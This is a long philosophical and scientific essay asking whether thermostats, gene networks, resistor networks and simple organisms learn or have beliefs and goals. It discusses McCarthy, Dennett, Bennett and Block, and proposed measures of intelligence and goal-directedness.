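Genes form networks, because the protein made from one gene can switch another on or off. Researchers model these networks with equations for how the amount of each protein rises and falls. They can choose one protein as the "response" and treat other changes as stimuli, like Pavlov's food and bell. In 2025 Federico Pigozzi and colleagues tested gene network models for conditioning in this way.

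It may seem odd that a network could learn while its wiring stays the same. An invented network with three rules shows how:

1. Food switches on the response.
2. Food and the bell together switch on gene M, which then keeps itself on.
3. The bell switches on the response, but only if M is already on.

At first, the bell alone produces no response. After one pairing with food, M stays on and the bell alone produces the response. Presenting the bell and food at separate times has no such effect, so the network also passes the control that Hennessey and colleagues used. It stores a single yes-or-no fact, no more than an ordinary thermostat does.

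So a system with very simple internal machinery can pass a strict behavioural test for conditioning. If *Paramecium* turns out to learn by association, that alone will be weak evidence that it has a mind.

Outside stimuli can also erase this kind of memory. *AI-Guided Resetting of Memories in Gene Regulatory Network Models* (2025) describes a search for such stimuli, which remove a trained response but leave every connection in place. The hope is to use them in medicine, where a drug can lose its effect over time as cells habituate to it. *AI-driven automated discovery tools reveal diverse behavioral competencies of biological networks* (2025) found that models based on biological data also reach the same end states after disturbances, without changes to their wiring. These results come from simulations, so experiments on living cells are needed to show how much of this happens in a body.

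### Resistors that train themselves

Dillavou, Stern and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration of Decentralized, Physics-Driven Learning*, built an electrical network that learns without a processor. Its resistors can change their own resistance. The experimenters apply voltages at some points (the inputs) and want particular voltages at others (the outputs). Current flows through the network in the way that dissipates the least power, which determines the output voltages. Training has to find resistances that produce the desired outputs.

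An invented example is a network of two 1-ohm resistors in series, with 6 volts at the top and 0 at the bottom. The output is the voltage at the point between them. It starts at 3 volts, and the trainer wants 4.

1. The trainer applies the inputs and leaves the output free. Each resistor has 3 volts across it.
2. The trainer nudges the output towards the target. The nudged value is V_C = ηV_D + (1 − η)V_F, where V_D is the desired voltage, V_F is the free one and η is the size of the nudge. If η is a half, the output goes to 3.5 volts. The upper resistor now has 2.5 volts across it and the lower one has 3.5.
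3. Each resistor's own circuitry compares its two voltages. If the nudge raised the voltage across it, its resistance goes up a little. If the nudge lowered the voltage, its resistance goes down.
4. The upper resistance therefore falls and the lower one rises, which moves the free output above 3 volts. The trainer then repeats the process.

The output reaches 4 volts when the lower resistance is twice the upper one. The nudge then has no effect because the output is already correct.

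The rule works because the free network always settles into the state that uses the least power possible. A resistor with voltage V across it uses V²/R, so the free network uses 9 + 9 = 18 watts and the nudged one uses 6.25 + 12.25 = 18.5. The gap between the two is never negative, and it is zero when the output is right. A resistor whose voltage rose under the nudge adds to the gap, so raising its resistance shrinks the gap. A resistor whose voltage fell subtracts from the gap, so lowering its resistance also shrinks it. Each small change therefore reduces the overall error, although each resistor responds only to the voltages across itself.

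One circuit can't be free and nudged at the same time, so Dillavou and colleagues built two identical copies and compared them resistor by resistor. Each resistor had 128 possible settings. Unlike Ashby's homeostat, the network doesn't search blindly, because the comparison shows which way to adjust each resistor. The method doesn't depend on electricity, since *Physical learning beyond the quasistatic limit* (2021) mentions mechanical networks that experimenters have trained by similarly comparing two states.

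Training changes how the material responds to small disturbances. Guzman, Martins and colleagues (2024), in *Microscopic imprints of learned solutions in adaptive resistor networks*, showed that a network's susceptibility, a measurable quantity describing how strongly it reacts to such disturbances, captures all the physical information relevant to what it has learned. In principle, someone could therefore work out what a network has learned by disturbing it slightly and measuring its response.

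The trainer still chooses the task and supplies the right answers, much as a householder sets the dial on a thermostat. But the network improves through experience, and it isn't alive. If we said that only organisms can learn, we would be separating the network from the slime mould by whether it is alive, and learning would no longer explain the difference.

### Shared arithmetic and shared ancestry

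Many of the biologists involved see their work as part of a research programme called basal cognition, which studies abilities such as memory, learning and decision-making in organisms with simple nervous systems or none. These organisms range from bacteria to planarians, flatworms that can regrow a lost head. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims (2025) write in *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* that basal cognition researchers start from particular abilities and ask how far back in evolution those abilities or their forerunners go, whereas others first define cognition and then ask which creatures qualify.

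The philosopher Carrie Figdor objects to part of this reasoning, according to Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims. She argues that a mathematical model such as feedback control can describe both a bacterium and an animal without showing how the two are related in evolution or whether the same concepts apply to both. The chain of draining totals in *Stentor* illustrates her point, because such a chain will produce faster relearning in anything, including a circuit. Finding the effect in both *Stentor* and rats therefore doesn't show that they inherited it from a common ancestor.

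Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims accept that researchers need to separate inherited similarities from ones that evolved independently, but they warn against deciding in advance that there is nothing to find. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr once called the search for corresponding genes in distant relatives "quite futile", but in the 1980s biologists discovered that very different animals use the same family of genes, the *Hox* genes, to lay out the body from head to tail. The discovery raised a new puzzle, because shared genes couldn't explain why a crab looks so different from a mole.

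There is some evidence of shared ancestry for learning too. Gershman and colleagues list molecules involved in animal memory that *Paramecium* or its relatives also have, including calmodulin, which responds to calcium, and several enzymes that modify proteins. This evidence is weak, because cells also use many of these molecules for jobs unrelated to memory. It would be stronger if blocking the same molecule disrupted the same stage of learning in a single cell and in an animal.

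Figdor's objection matters most to anyone who hopes to explain human memory by studying slime moulds. It matters less to the question of whether learning separates minds from mechanisms, because a resistor network that learns is enough to cast doubt on this distinction, even though it has no ancestors.

Nejad Kourki (2025) also warns against defining cognition too broadly, arguing in *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* that if any regulation or responsiveness counts, nothing distinguishes cognition from the rest of life. The paper instead traces the narrower ability of cells to coordinate their activity. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, would measure how efficiently a living system solves problems. This makes the boundary between cognition and the rest of life less important, but leaves open how each system solves its problems.

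The learners described here store very different things. A trained slime mould stores something like a record of its recent exposure to quinine. The three-rule gene network stores one fact about two stimuli. The resistor network stores an entire relation between inputs and outputs, but only the one its trainer chose. A child who learns that tonic water is bitter but harmless can use that knowledge for purposes they didn't have in mind at the first sip, such as warning a friend about the taste or pouring some into a brother's lemonade as a prank. None of the experiments on cells or circuits shows anything close to this. Very simple systems can learn in some way, but there may still be a threshold for learning that can serve a purpose the learner acquires only later.

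## When a machine can be said to have beliefs and goals

A child who warns a friend about tonic water believes that it tastes bitter and wants to spare the friend a nasty surprise. People explain most of each other's actions by finding a belief and a desire that together make sense of them. The computer scientist John McCarthy and the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that such explanations also apply to some machines, and both used the thermostat as their simplest case. If they are right, a thermostat has beliefs and goals, though far fewer than a person has.

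### Three beliefs and one goal

McCarthy (1979) argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that an engineer can have a program's complete code and still not know what it will do next, because its current state is usually hidden and a full simulation might run a billion times too slowly. It can be quicker to work out what the program believes. For example, if a shared computer won't run someone's job, it may wrongly believe that the user's quota has run out, and an engineer can check that without understanding most of the code.

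McCarthy wrote B(s, p) for the claim that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. The sentence is in the language of whoever is describing the machine, so the machine itself need not contain any sentences. He doubted that any single formula of this kind could settle what every machine believes in every setting. Instead he listed criteria for judging a whole set of ascribed beliefs:

1. The set includes the fairly obvious consequences of some of its members.
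2. The beliefs change in sensible ways, through observation, messages or inference, and not too quickly.
3. They are as consistent as possible.
4. Some of them express goals, and the machine does what it believes will achieve those goals.
5. If the machine makes assertions, it believes them, unless it has a goal that involves lying.
6. Some beliefs may be about the machine itself, such as a belief that it doesn't know how to fly to Boston.
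7. The fewer beliefs it takes to account for the behaviour, the better.

A stone has no beliefs under the last criterion, because beliefs would not help explain anything it does. McCarthy compared the method to breaking a code. A codebreaker guesses a cipher and checks whether it turns the message into sensible text. This never proves that the solution is unique, but codebreakers almost never find a second one unless the message is very short.

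McCarthy attributed three possible beliefs to a simple on-off thermostat, that the room is too cold, too hot or all right, and one goal, that the room should be all right. The beliefs come from observation, don't conflict, and lead to actions that serve the goal. He attributed to it no opinion about the weather, the battle of Waterloo or even whether the heat is on. It has no beliefs about its own beliefs. It doesn't understand the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence we use to describe its belief belongs to our language, not to the thermostat.

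McCarthy admitted that describing a thermostat as having beliefs is only modestly useful. It helped him think about a fault in his own house, where the upstairs was too hot. He reasoned that either the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. Neither thermostat was at fault, and a plumber found a stuck valve. McCarthy also pointed out that complexity isn't what matters, since a car is more complex than a thermostat but it is hard to say what a car believes or wants.

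In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), McCarthy replied to John Searle, who had dismissed the idea that thermostats have beliefs. McCarthy compared the thermostat's beliefs to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody needs a number system to count no apples or one apple, but a number system should still include 0 and 1. Likewise, a theory of belief should cover the simplest cases along with the interesting ones. He added that if we tell a child that a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, the child will understand what is going to happen.

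This is good advice for building a theory, but it doesn't show that thermostats belong in the series. Mathematicians accept 0 and 1 as numbers partly because the ordinary rules of addition work for them. The thermostat, by contrast, satisfies McCarthy's criteria largely because the demanding ones have nothing to apply to. It draws no inferences, makes no assertions and has no beliefs about itself. McCarthy also argued that the same three beliefs fit thermostats with very different mechanisms. They do, but so does the rule "heat on below 19 degrees, off above 21", which doesn't mention beliefs.

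### The lectern and the Martians

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. Taking the physical stance means applying the laws of nature to its material parts. Taking the design stance means assuming that it will work as its designer intended, as people do when they set an alarm clock without knowing what is inside. Taking the intentional stance means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will do whatever best serves those wants. Someone playing against a good chess computer has little hope of predicting its moves by tracing its circuits or program, and does better to ask what the best move would be.

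At that time Dennett claimed only that the strategy works, and considered it irrelevant whether the computer "really" had beliefs. Ten years later, in *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) held that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word".

Dennett saw that this criterion might count too many things as having beliefs. We could predict that a lectern in a lecture hall will stay put by treating it as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. He answered that the strategy gains us nothing in this case, because we already knew that the lectern wouldn't move and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, the intentional stance often gives predictions that we can't get in any other practical way.

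That answer seems to make belief depend on the observer's ignorance. An engineer who understands a thermostat's wiring can predict what it will do without mentioning beliefs. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians so good at physics that they could predict people in the same way, particle by particle. If a thermostat stops having beliefs once an engineer understands it, people should stop having beliefs once such Martians understand them.

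Dennett replied that these Martians would miss something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict every movement of the fingers and every vibration of the vocal cords. But the broker could have placed the order with countless other movements, and the market would have reacted the same way. All those movements are ways of ordering 500 shares, and someone who sees only particles doesn't see that.

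In another of Dennett's examples, a human and a Martian overhear a woman on the telephone with someone who is bringing the boss home within the hour. She asks this person to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. To reach the same prediction, the Martian has to calculate every turn and every narrowly avoided collision, so the human's success looks like magic to the Martian. Dennett concluded that people can choose whether to use the intentional stance, but that how well it works is an objective fact.

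Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, made this more exact. His example is ten rows of ninety dots that form five black bars on a white background. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Describing each row as "ten black, ten white, and so on" takes far fewer, even with a list of exceptions for a few stray dots. Dennett counted a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of it. So when attributing a belief proves useful to an observer, that success is evidence of a regularity that was already there, and isn't what makes the belief real.

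This is a good answer to the charge that beliefs exist only in the eye of the beholder, but it implies that two observers could find different patterns in the same person, which many people will dislike. Dennett imagined Brown and Jones, who each predict the behavior of a woman called Ella well over the years but attribute different beliefs to her. One expects her to kill herself and the other doesn't. Even if she does, the one who didn't expect it may have been right just as often in other cases, and Dennett accepted that there may be no deeper fact about which account gives her real beliefs.

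The thermostat raises the same problem on a tiny scale. McCarthy denied it any opinion about whether the heat is on, while Dennett was willing to grant it one about the boiler. Probably no discovery about the device would settle their disagreement. In McCarthy's terms, a thermostat is a very short coded message that many solutions fit, while a human life is such a long one that any two good solutions would have to agree about at least most of it.

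No short physical description covers all the ways a stockbroker can order shares, but "heat on below 19 degrees, off above 21" covers everything the thermostat does. Adding that the thermostat believes the room is too cold makes the description longer without helping anyone predict more, so an engineer who never thinks about beliefs misses nothing. The Martian argument, Dennett's best argument that human beliefs are real, is therefore also a reason to doubt that thermostats have beliefs.

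### Adding to the thermostat

Dennett took a different route from the thermostat to the person, beginning by removing most of the content from the thermostat's supposed beliefs, since it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. Its internal workings justify attributing to it only the beliefs that some A is too F and that doing K will change this. With a different sensor and a different output, the same control unit could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Its states concern the temperature of a particular room only because someone connected it to that room's boiler.

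He then imagined improving it a little at a time:

- It gets an eye that can recognise people huddled and shivering, and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is.
- It learns some geography, so that if it finds out that it is in Winnipeg in December, it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold.
- It chooses its own fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping.

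Each addition gives the internal states more to do and leaves fewer other jobs that the device could perform. A unit that recognises shivering people and shops for fuel would be useless in a water tank. If someone moved it to new surroundings, it would detect the change and adjust. Eventually only one interpretation of its states is practical, on which they are about heat and about this room, although others remain possible in principle. (Whether such states are about heat in their own right, or only because of what the designers had in mind, is a further dispute.)

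Dennett concluded that there is "no magic moment" at which a device starts to represent the world. A simple thermostat represents it minimally, a household robot more fully, and a person most fully of all. He said these differences are of degree, but so great that understanding a thermostat's internal organization helps very little in understanding a person's.

Dennett adds to a thermostat step by step and finds no magic moment when it starts to have beliefs. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the whole difference is one of degree. Sand added grain by grain eventually makes a heap, though no single grain makes the difference and the first grain was not a heap at all. Each of Dennett's additions could likewise be too small to turn a non-believer into a believer, even if the plain thermostat had no beliefs. He therefore needs a separate reason to think that the plain thermostat has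 even minimal beliefs.

### Bennett's unity condition

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett agreed with much of Dennett's approach but wanted a stricter test. Bennett (1993) pointed out in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that chemistry can in principle explain any single movement an animal makes, and more deeply than its wants and thoughts can. People might prefer to talk about wants because they don't know the chemistry, or because they are free to look at the animal however they like. But that same freedom would let them attribute wants to thermostats. Bennett argued that explaining behavior by wants and thoughts is legitimate only when it unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common, a requirement he called the unity condition.

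He gave the example of a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. A single link between one kind of stimulus and one kind of movement explains all of this behaviour, so saying that the creature wants food and thinks it can get some adds nothing to the explanation.

A second animal finds food by various smells and sounds, and gets it by running, swimming, climbing or killing. In each case the animal could do something to get food and did it, though no single stimulus or movement is common to all the cases. Anyone who sees this pattern can predict that the animal will dig if the food is underground, even if they have never seen it dig.

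The same variety makes it possible to say when an animal is wrong. Suppose an animal snaps up flies and, occasionally, a piece of bark blown past by the wind. It may have mistaken the bark for a fly, or it may only ever have wanted something small and dark. If it also catches flies in other ways and passes up every other chance to eat bark, the first explanation is better. A thermostat with a candle under it may be wrong about the room or right about the air around its sensor, and it has no other behaviour that could help us decide between the two.

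So the thermostat fails the unity condition. Bennett allowed that it has the "bare skeleton" of a believer, because it does a certain thing when that will bring about a certain result. An ordinary vending machine lacks even this, since it does nothing to get coins. He thought that the case for ascribing beliefs can be stronger or weaker, but that some things don't qualify at all. Ashby's homeostat probably doesn't qualify either, because a single rule for moving its switches covers everything it tries.

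Machines can meet this condition. Dennett's improved thermostat does, because the things it responds to (a shivering guest, a spoken complaint, a December date in Winnipeg) have no physical feature in common, and neither do the things it does (lighting a boiler, ordering fuel). *AI Wellbeing* (2025) makes a similar point about a language agent, a program that uses a language model to decide what to do. The agent has many conversations over a day, and a party gradually takes shape. Little besides the goal of holding the party unites those conversations or explains the result.

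A harder case for Bennett is a thermostat with three fixed responses. It lights the boiler, switches to an electric heater if the boiler fails, and opens the blinds when the sun is out. "It does whatever will warm the room" describes all three actions, but someone who had seen them would have little reason to expect a fourth. Bennett noticed this gap in his own earlier work. He argued that the pattern has to hold for a reason, or it won't support predictions about new cases. For animals he found two possible reasons. Evolution may have kept a collection of mechanisms because they all helped to get food, or the animal may learn which actions bring food. Learning is too widespread to separate minds from mechanisms by itself, but it can help to justify attributing beliefs to a creature with many ways of reaching the same end.

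### Block's table of conversations

Bennett's test depends only on behaviour and its surroundings. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block argued that no behaviour, however varied, is enough to make something intelligent. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone says.

He imagined a team of programmers who write down every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one side always replies sensibly. The team might base the replies on one person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. A very simple machine then uses the list:

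1. A judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types C, and the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them.
4. This continues until the hour is up.

The machine would reply sensibly to everything, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a clever pun, one of the programmers had thought of that pun. He compared the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block claimed only that looking up replies isn't enough for intelligence. He did not claim that all intelligent beings must work as people do, and he admitted that he couldn't say exactly how rich their processing must be.

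The example also threatens Dennett's criterion, because for an hour the best way to predict the machine would be to treat it as Aunt Bertha, with all her beliefs and wishes. An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine, since Block himself put the number of conversations at around 10^1500, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that it only has to be logically possible, because his opponents were making a claim about what intelligence *is*. According to Block, Dennett suggested adding that an intelligent system must produce its replies without a search that grows exponentially. Block answered that this concedes his point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the system.

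Block is right about that, but the size of his table also explains why behaviour is usually good evidence of how a system works inside. If a table can't produce hours of sensible conversation in a universe like ours, whatever does produce it must work another way. Short tests are less reliable, as Block noted, because a smaller table with a few verbal tricks might do as well as a bored or distracted person.

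A thermostat, by contrast, can easily be built as a table with three rows, for a room that is too cold, too warm or in between. But if yes-or-no sensors are added and every combination of readings needs its own row, ten sensors require 1,024 rows, a hundred require about 10^30, and ten more multiply the total by about a thousand. Dennett made the same point about designing complex systems, where ten per cent more inputs can make the internal design many times more complicated. He inferred that the brain must use some compact system of representation that can extend to new cases almost without limit, perhaps something like a language.

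This complicates his gradual progression from the thermostat to the person. A designer can add senses and actions one at a time, but a method that works for the first few becomes impossible long before the device can do what a person does. There may be a threshold in how systems produce their behaviour, even if the behaviour improves in small steps.

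## Measuring how capable a system is and how far its goals reach

If a thermostat and a person differ only in degree, the person should have more of some quantity. Researchers have proposed formulas for how well a system does across many tasks, how strongly its behaviour indicates a goal, and how much faster than chance it solves a problem. A thermostat can be scored on each, but it scores near the bottom on one and gets the maximum on another.

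### Success across all possible tasks

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent answers with an action. One of their examples would suit a thermostat. The environment sends "cold" with a reward of 0, "warm" with a reward of 1, or "hot" with a reward of 0.3. The agent's score is

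Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect in environment μ, which is never more than 1. ℓ(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. (Legg and Hutter call this length K, but K means something else below.) The sum covers every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so success in an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as success in one that takes 20.

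The weights come from Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although Legg and Hutter give a more complicated formula that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. They wanted agents that expect simple patterns to do better on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of the razor. There is good reason to be uneasy about it, because advice about what to believe doesn't imply that success in simple surroundings matters more. Many human talents, such as guessing what a friend will find funny, are suited to surroundings that would take an enormous program to describe. Legg and Hutter concede that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for the human senses.

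The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random comes near the bottom. One that records which actions brought rewards after each observation does better, because it can exploit simple regularities almost anywhere. If it also looks two turns ahead, it can do well on a playground slide, where climbing earns nothing but sliding down earns sixteen times as much as resting at the bottom. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue ranks below even the simplest of these learners. Under new rules, it would have been useless until engineers reprogrammed it, while the chess champion Garry Kasparov would still have been a formidable player.

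A thermostat is narrower still. It does well in environments that reward heating a cold room. But for each of these there is another, almost as simple, where the switch has the opposite effect, and the thermostat cannot detect which one it is in. So there is no general reason to expect it to score higher overall than a device that switches at random.

Legg and Hutter's intelligence score depends on the programming language used to describe the environments. They point out that changing the language changes the length of any environment's shortest description by at most a fixed number of bits, but in their formula a ten-bit change alters the environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand. Someone could design a language in which a single bit stands for the thermostat's room and every other description is one bit longer. The room would then carry half the total weight, and the thermostat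 would rank among the most intelligent agents possible. The formula doesn't rule out such a language, though nobody would choose it for any other purpose. No one can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment.

The formula also does not account for differences in aims. Every agent has the same goal, which is to collect reward, and the environment determines what earns it. Someone who would rather read a novel than collect the reward gets a low score, however capable they are.

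### How strongly behaviour points to a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, started from Dennett's idea that we can attribute goals to a system when this helps us predict it. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, puts a number on how much it helps. In their main example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side, equally often on each. The calculation goes like this:

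1. Suppose that the mouse wants the cheese. Work out how mice at every level of skill would behave, assuming nothing about them except how often they succeed.
2. Find the level of skill that best predicts what the real mouse does.
3. Take the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to the mouse's actual choices.
4. Subtract the same figure for a prediction that treats left and right as equally likely.

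If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. The even-odds prediction gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that wanders at random scores 0, and one that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

A thermostat that always turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm therefore also scores 0.69, as does a person who does the same job by hand. The maximum rises with the number of options and decisions, but this does little to separate people from thermostats. Someone who always picks the best of a thousand options scores 6.9, and so does a thermostat over ten on-off decisions that each have one right answer. MacDermott and colleagues explain that the score is the amount of evidence that a system is pursuing a goal rather than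 acting at random. A very simple device can provide a lot of this evidence if we watch it long enough.

Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that a system was pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues put a simulated agent in a grid with a cliff along one edge and enlarged the target area from one square to four. The agent behaved as well as possible each time, but its score for pursuing the target fell because more ways of behaving would have got it there. A thermostat would similarly give little evidence of pursuing comfort if any temperature from 10 to 30 degrees counted as comfortable.

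A thermostat scores zero for controlling the temperature outdoors, because nothing it does affects the weather. If an electrician wires it backwards, it still scores 0.69 for keeping the room comfortable, because it keeps the room uncomfortable too reliably for that to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who objects to this can put a minus sign on the score in such cases.

The more serious difficulty is that someone has to choose which goal to test. Any machine that follows a fixed rule gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing what it does. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) concluded that no objective measure is possible. They asked how anyone could tell whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. In another of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse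 ends up in it whichever way it goes. Whether the mouse counts as pursuing black holes depends on how someone sets up the model.

Ordinary behaviour often fits many goals, but experiments can rule some of them out. A thermostat might be trying to keep the whole room at 20 degrees or only the air around its sensor. A candle under the sensor separates these goals, because it warms only that air. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such interventions might distinguish true goals from ones that merely fit. These tests keep moving a thermostat's apparent goal closer to its mechanism, from the room to the air around the sensor and then, if someone holds the metal strip against its contact, to the strip itself. They often move a person's apparent goal outwards, since someone who wants a warm room and notices the candle will take it away.

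### Comparing a system with blind search

Chis-Ciure and Levin measure intelligence by how much better a system does than random search. Their formula is

K = log10(τ_blind / τ_agent)

where τ_blind is the average cost of reaching the goal by random moves and τ_agent is the system's own average cost. The cost can be time, energy or simply the number of moves. K is 0 for a system that does no better than chance, and each additional point means that it is ten times more efficient.

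To calculate K, someone must first describe the problem by specifying the states the system can be in, the moves between them, the moves that are physically impossible, how good each state is, and how many steps ahead the system looks. The random searcher must be subject to the same costs and impossible moves as the system.

Suppose a walker has to cover a line of ten steps. A wall at the start means the only move from there is forward. A walker who goes straight to the end needs 10 moves, and one who chooses each direction at random needs 100 on average, so K is log10(100/10) = 1. From position i, the random walker needs 100 − i² more moves on average, which is still 19 when the end is one step away.

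The line could also stand for a room that has to warm up by ten degrees. A thermostat that keeps the heater on all the way scores 1, and so do a heater that is stuck on and a marble that rolls straight down a slope of ten steps. K measures only how directly a system gets to the end, so it can't show whether a measurement guided the system there.

If the line is 100 steps long, the random walker needs 10,000 moves and the direct one needs 100, so K is 2. If the line is 1,000 steps long, K is 3. The direct walker follows the same rule of moving away from the wall both times. Chis-Ciure and Levin hold that dividing by the effort of blind search corrects for the difficulty of the task, but here K rises just because the line is longer.

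Treating uphill moves as physically impossible would exclude the marble. A random marble would then roll straight down too, so K would be 0. That seems right for marbles, but someone has to decide whether the wiring that turns on the heater in the cold is part of the thermostat's strategy or another physical constraint. The thermostat scores 1 if the wiring is part of its strategy and 0 if it is a constraint.

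Chis-Ciure and Levin apply the formula to an amoeba, *Dictyostelium*, which crawls up a chemical gradient towards food 100 micrometres away, about ten times its own length. They estimate that a random search would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds, based on measurements of how the cells wander without a gradient. They assume the real journey takes about 100 seconds, which gives a K of 2.18 to 2.30. Another standard formula for random movement would halve the search time and lower K by 0.3.

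The figure for the real journey matters more. Chis-Ciure and Levin also report that the amoeba extends a projection about 3 micrometres long roughly every 15 seconds. If each projection moves the cell forward by that full length, travelling 100 micrometres takes about 500 seconds, and K is about 1.5. The amoeba still does much better than chance, so this result is fairly reliable.

### Flatworms in barium

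Their other case is the flatworm *Dugesia japonica*. When biologists put the worms in a barium solution, the heads of about 83% of them break down within three days. The worms then grow new heads that tolerate barium, which are complete by day 37. Levin notes that flatworms never meet barium in nature, so evolution is unlikely to have given them a ready-made response. The worms lose their tolerance after 30 days in fresh water, which suggests that they had changed how active their genes were, not the genes themselves.

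About 2,700 gene sequences were either more active or less active in the new heads than in normal ones. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that a worm needs to change ten of these together, which gives about 5.6 × 10^27 possible combinations. They imagine 100,000 stem cells that each try a new combination every 30 hours. Trying them all would take about 6 × 10^27 seconds, far longer than the age of the universe. The worms took 37 days, or 3.2 million seconds, so K is about 21.

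This calculation in effect assumes that only one combination works. If others work too, a random search finds one much sooner:

| Combinations that work | Time for blind search | K |
|---|---|---|
| Only one | 2 × 10^20 years | 21 |
| One in a billion billion | 34 billion years | 11.5 |
| One in a billion | 34 years | 2.5 |
| One in 3 million | 37 days | 0 |

If one combination in a billion worked, more than five billion billion would still work, and the flatworm's K would be about the same as the amoeba's. K would rise to about 38 if a blind search had to find a single set of ten among all of the worms' roughly 138,000 known gene sequences. Without knowing how many combinations work, nobody can say whether the estimate is too high or too low, though Chis-Ciure and Levin call it conservative.

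The blind searcher also has to get all ten genes right at once. If changing each gene helped a little by itself, a search that kept its partial successes would be far quicker, as with the switches on Ashby's homeostat. The cells may also have done little searching. Levin suggests that they might recognise the stress from barium as a familiar type, like the overexcitation of nerve cells in epilepsy, and use an old solution. Most of the searching would then have happened during evolution, much as a thermostat's designer finds out in advance that a cold room needs a heater.

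The regeneration is still remarkable, but K is 21 only under a particular assumption about what the worm had to find. We can't tell from the experiment whether that assumption is true.

### Whether a scale needs a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argued that nobody can avoid choices of this kind. They define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and often use the thermostat as an example. They give four conditions for agency, and whether a system meets each one depends on a decision by the observer:

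- An agent has a boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. A thermostat might include its boiler or not.
- It is the source of its own actions. A bird flaps its wings, but a wall only falls when a wrecking ball hits it. In more complicated cases, the answer depends on which causes someone includes in the model.
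- It has a goal. We could say that even a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock, so we need some rule for which goals to take seriously.
- It adapts. A thermostat changes its output when the room cools, but it never changes its rule, and an observer can count either sort of change as adaptation.

Abel and colleagues call a full set of such decisions a reference frame, and conclude that a system has agency only relative to one.

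Speed can be measured as long as people say what it is relative to. A passenger who walks forward through a train may be moving at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the carriage and 105 relative to the track. Similarly, once someone has fixed the problem space for the ten-step line, everyone who does the sum will find that K is 1. So a scale can depend on a frame, and Rajcic and Søgaard's doubts about objectivity don't show that the scores are a matter of taste.

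But physicists also have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another. Nobody has such rules for agency, and Abel and colleagues leave open both the mathematics of frames and how to choose between them. Until someone supplies these, it makes little sense to subtract the amoeba's 2 from the flatworm's 21 and conclude that the worm is 19 points more intelligent, because the scores come from different problems, moving through space for the amoeba and choosing genes for the flatworm.

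Some rankings hold across many frames even without conversion rules. If any change in output counts as adaptation, the thermostat and the homeostat both adapt. If only a change of rule counts, the homeostat adapts and the thermostat doesn't. If the rule for changing rules has to change, neither adapts. The thermostat never ranks above the homeostat, and a person, who can change all three, ranks at least as high as either machine in every frame. This supports saying that people are more adaptable than thermostats, but it doesn't show by how much.

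### How far goals reach

*The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (Levin, 2019) proposed comparing systems by the size of their goals. Levin's "cognitive light cone" is the region of space and time that contains everything a system can measure and tries to regulate. A tick's light cone is tiny because the tick has little memory and acts on what is right next to it. A dog remembers a lot, but can't be made to care about what will happen in the next town in a month. People plan decades ahead, and some work for the future of humanity beyond their own lifetimes.

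In the later paper, Levin says that the cone shows the size of a system's goals, not the range of its senses. A telescope can detect a galaxy but has no goal involving it. A thermostat's cone covers one room for a few minutes. Levin calls simple circuits like this a candidate for the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity, arguing that true goals, whatever they are, must have evolved from some minimal version.

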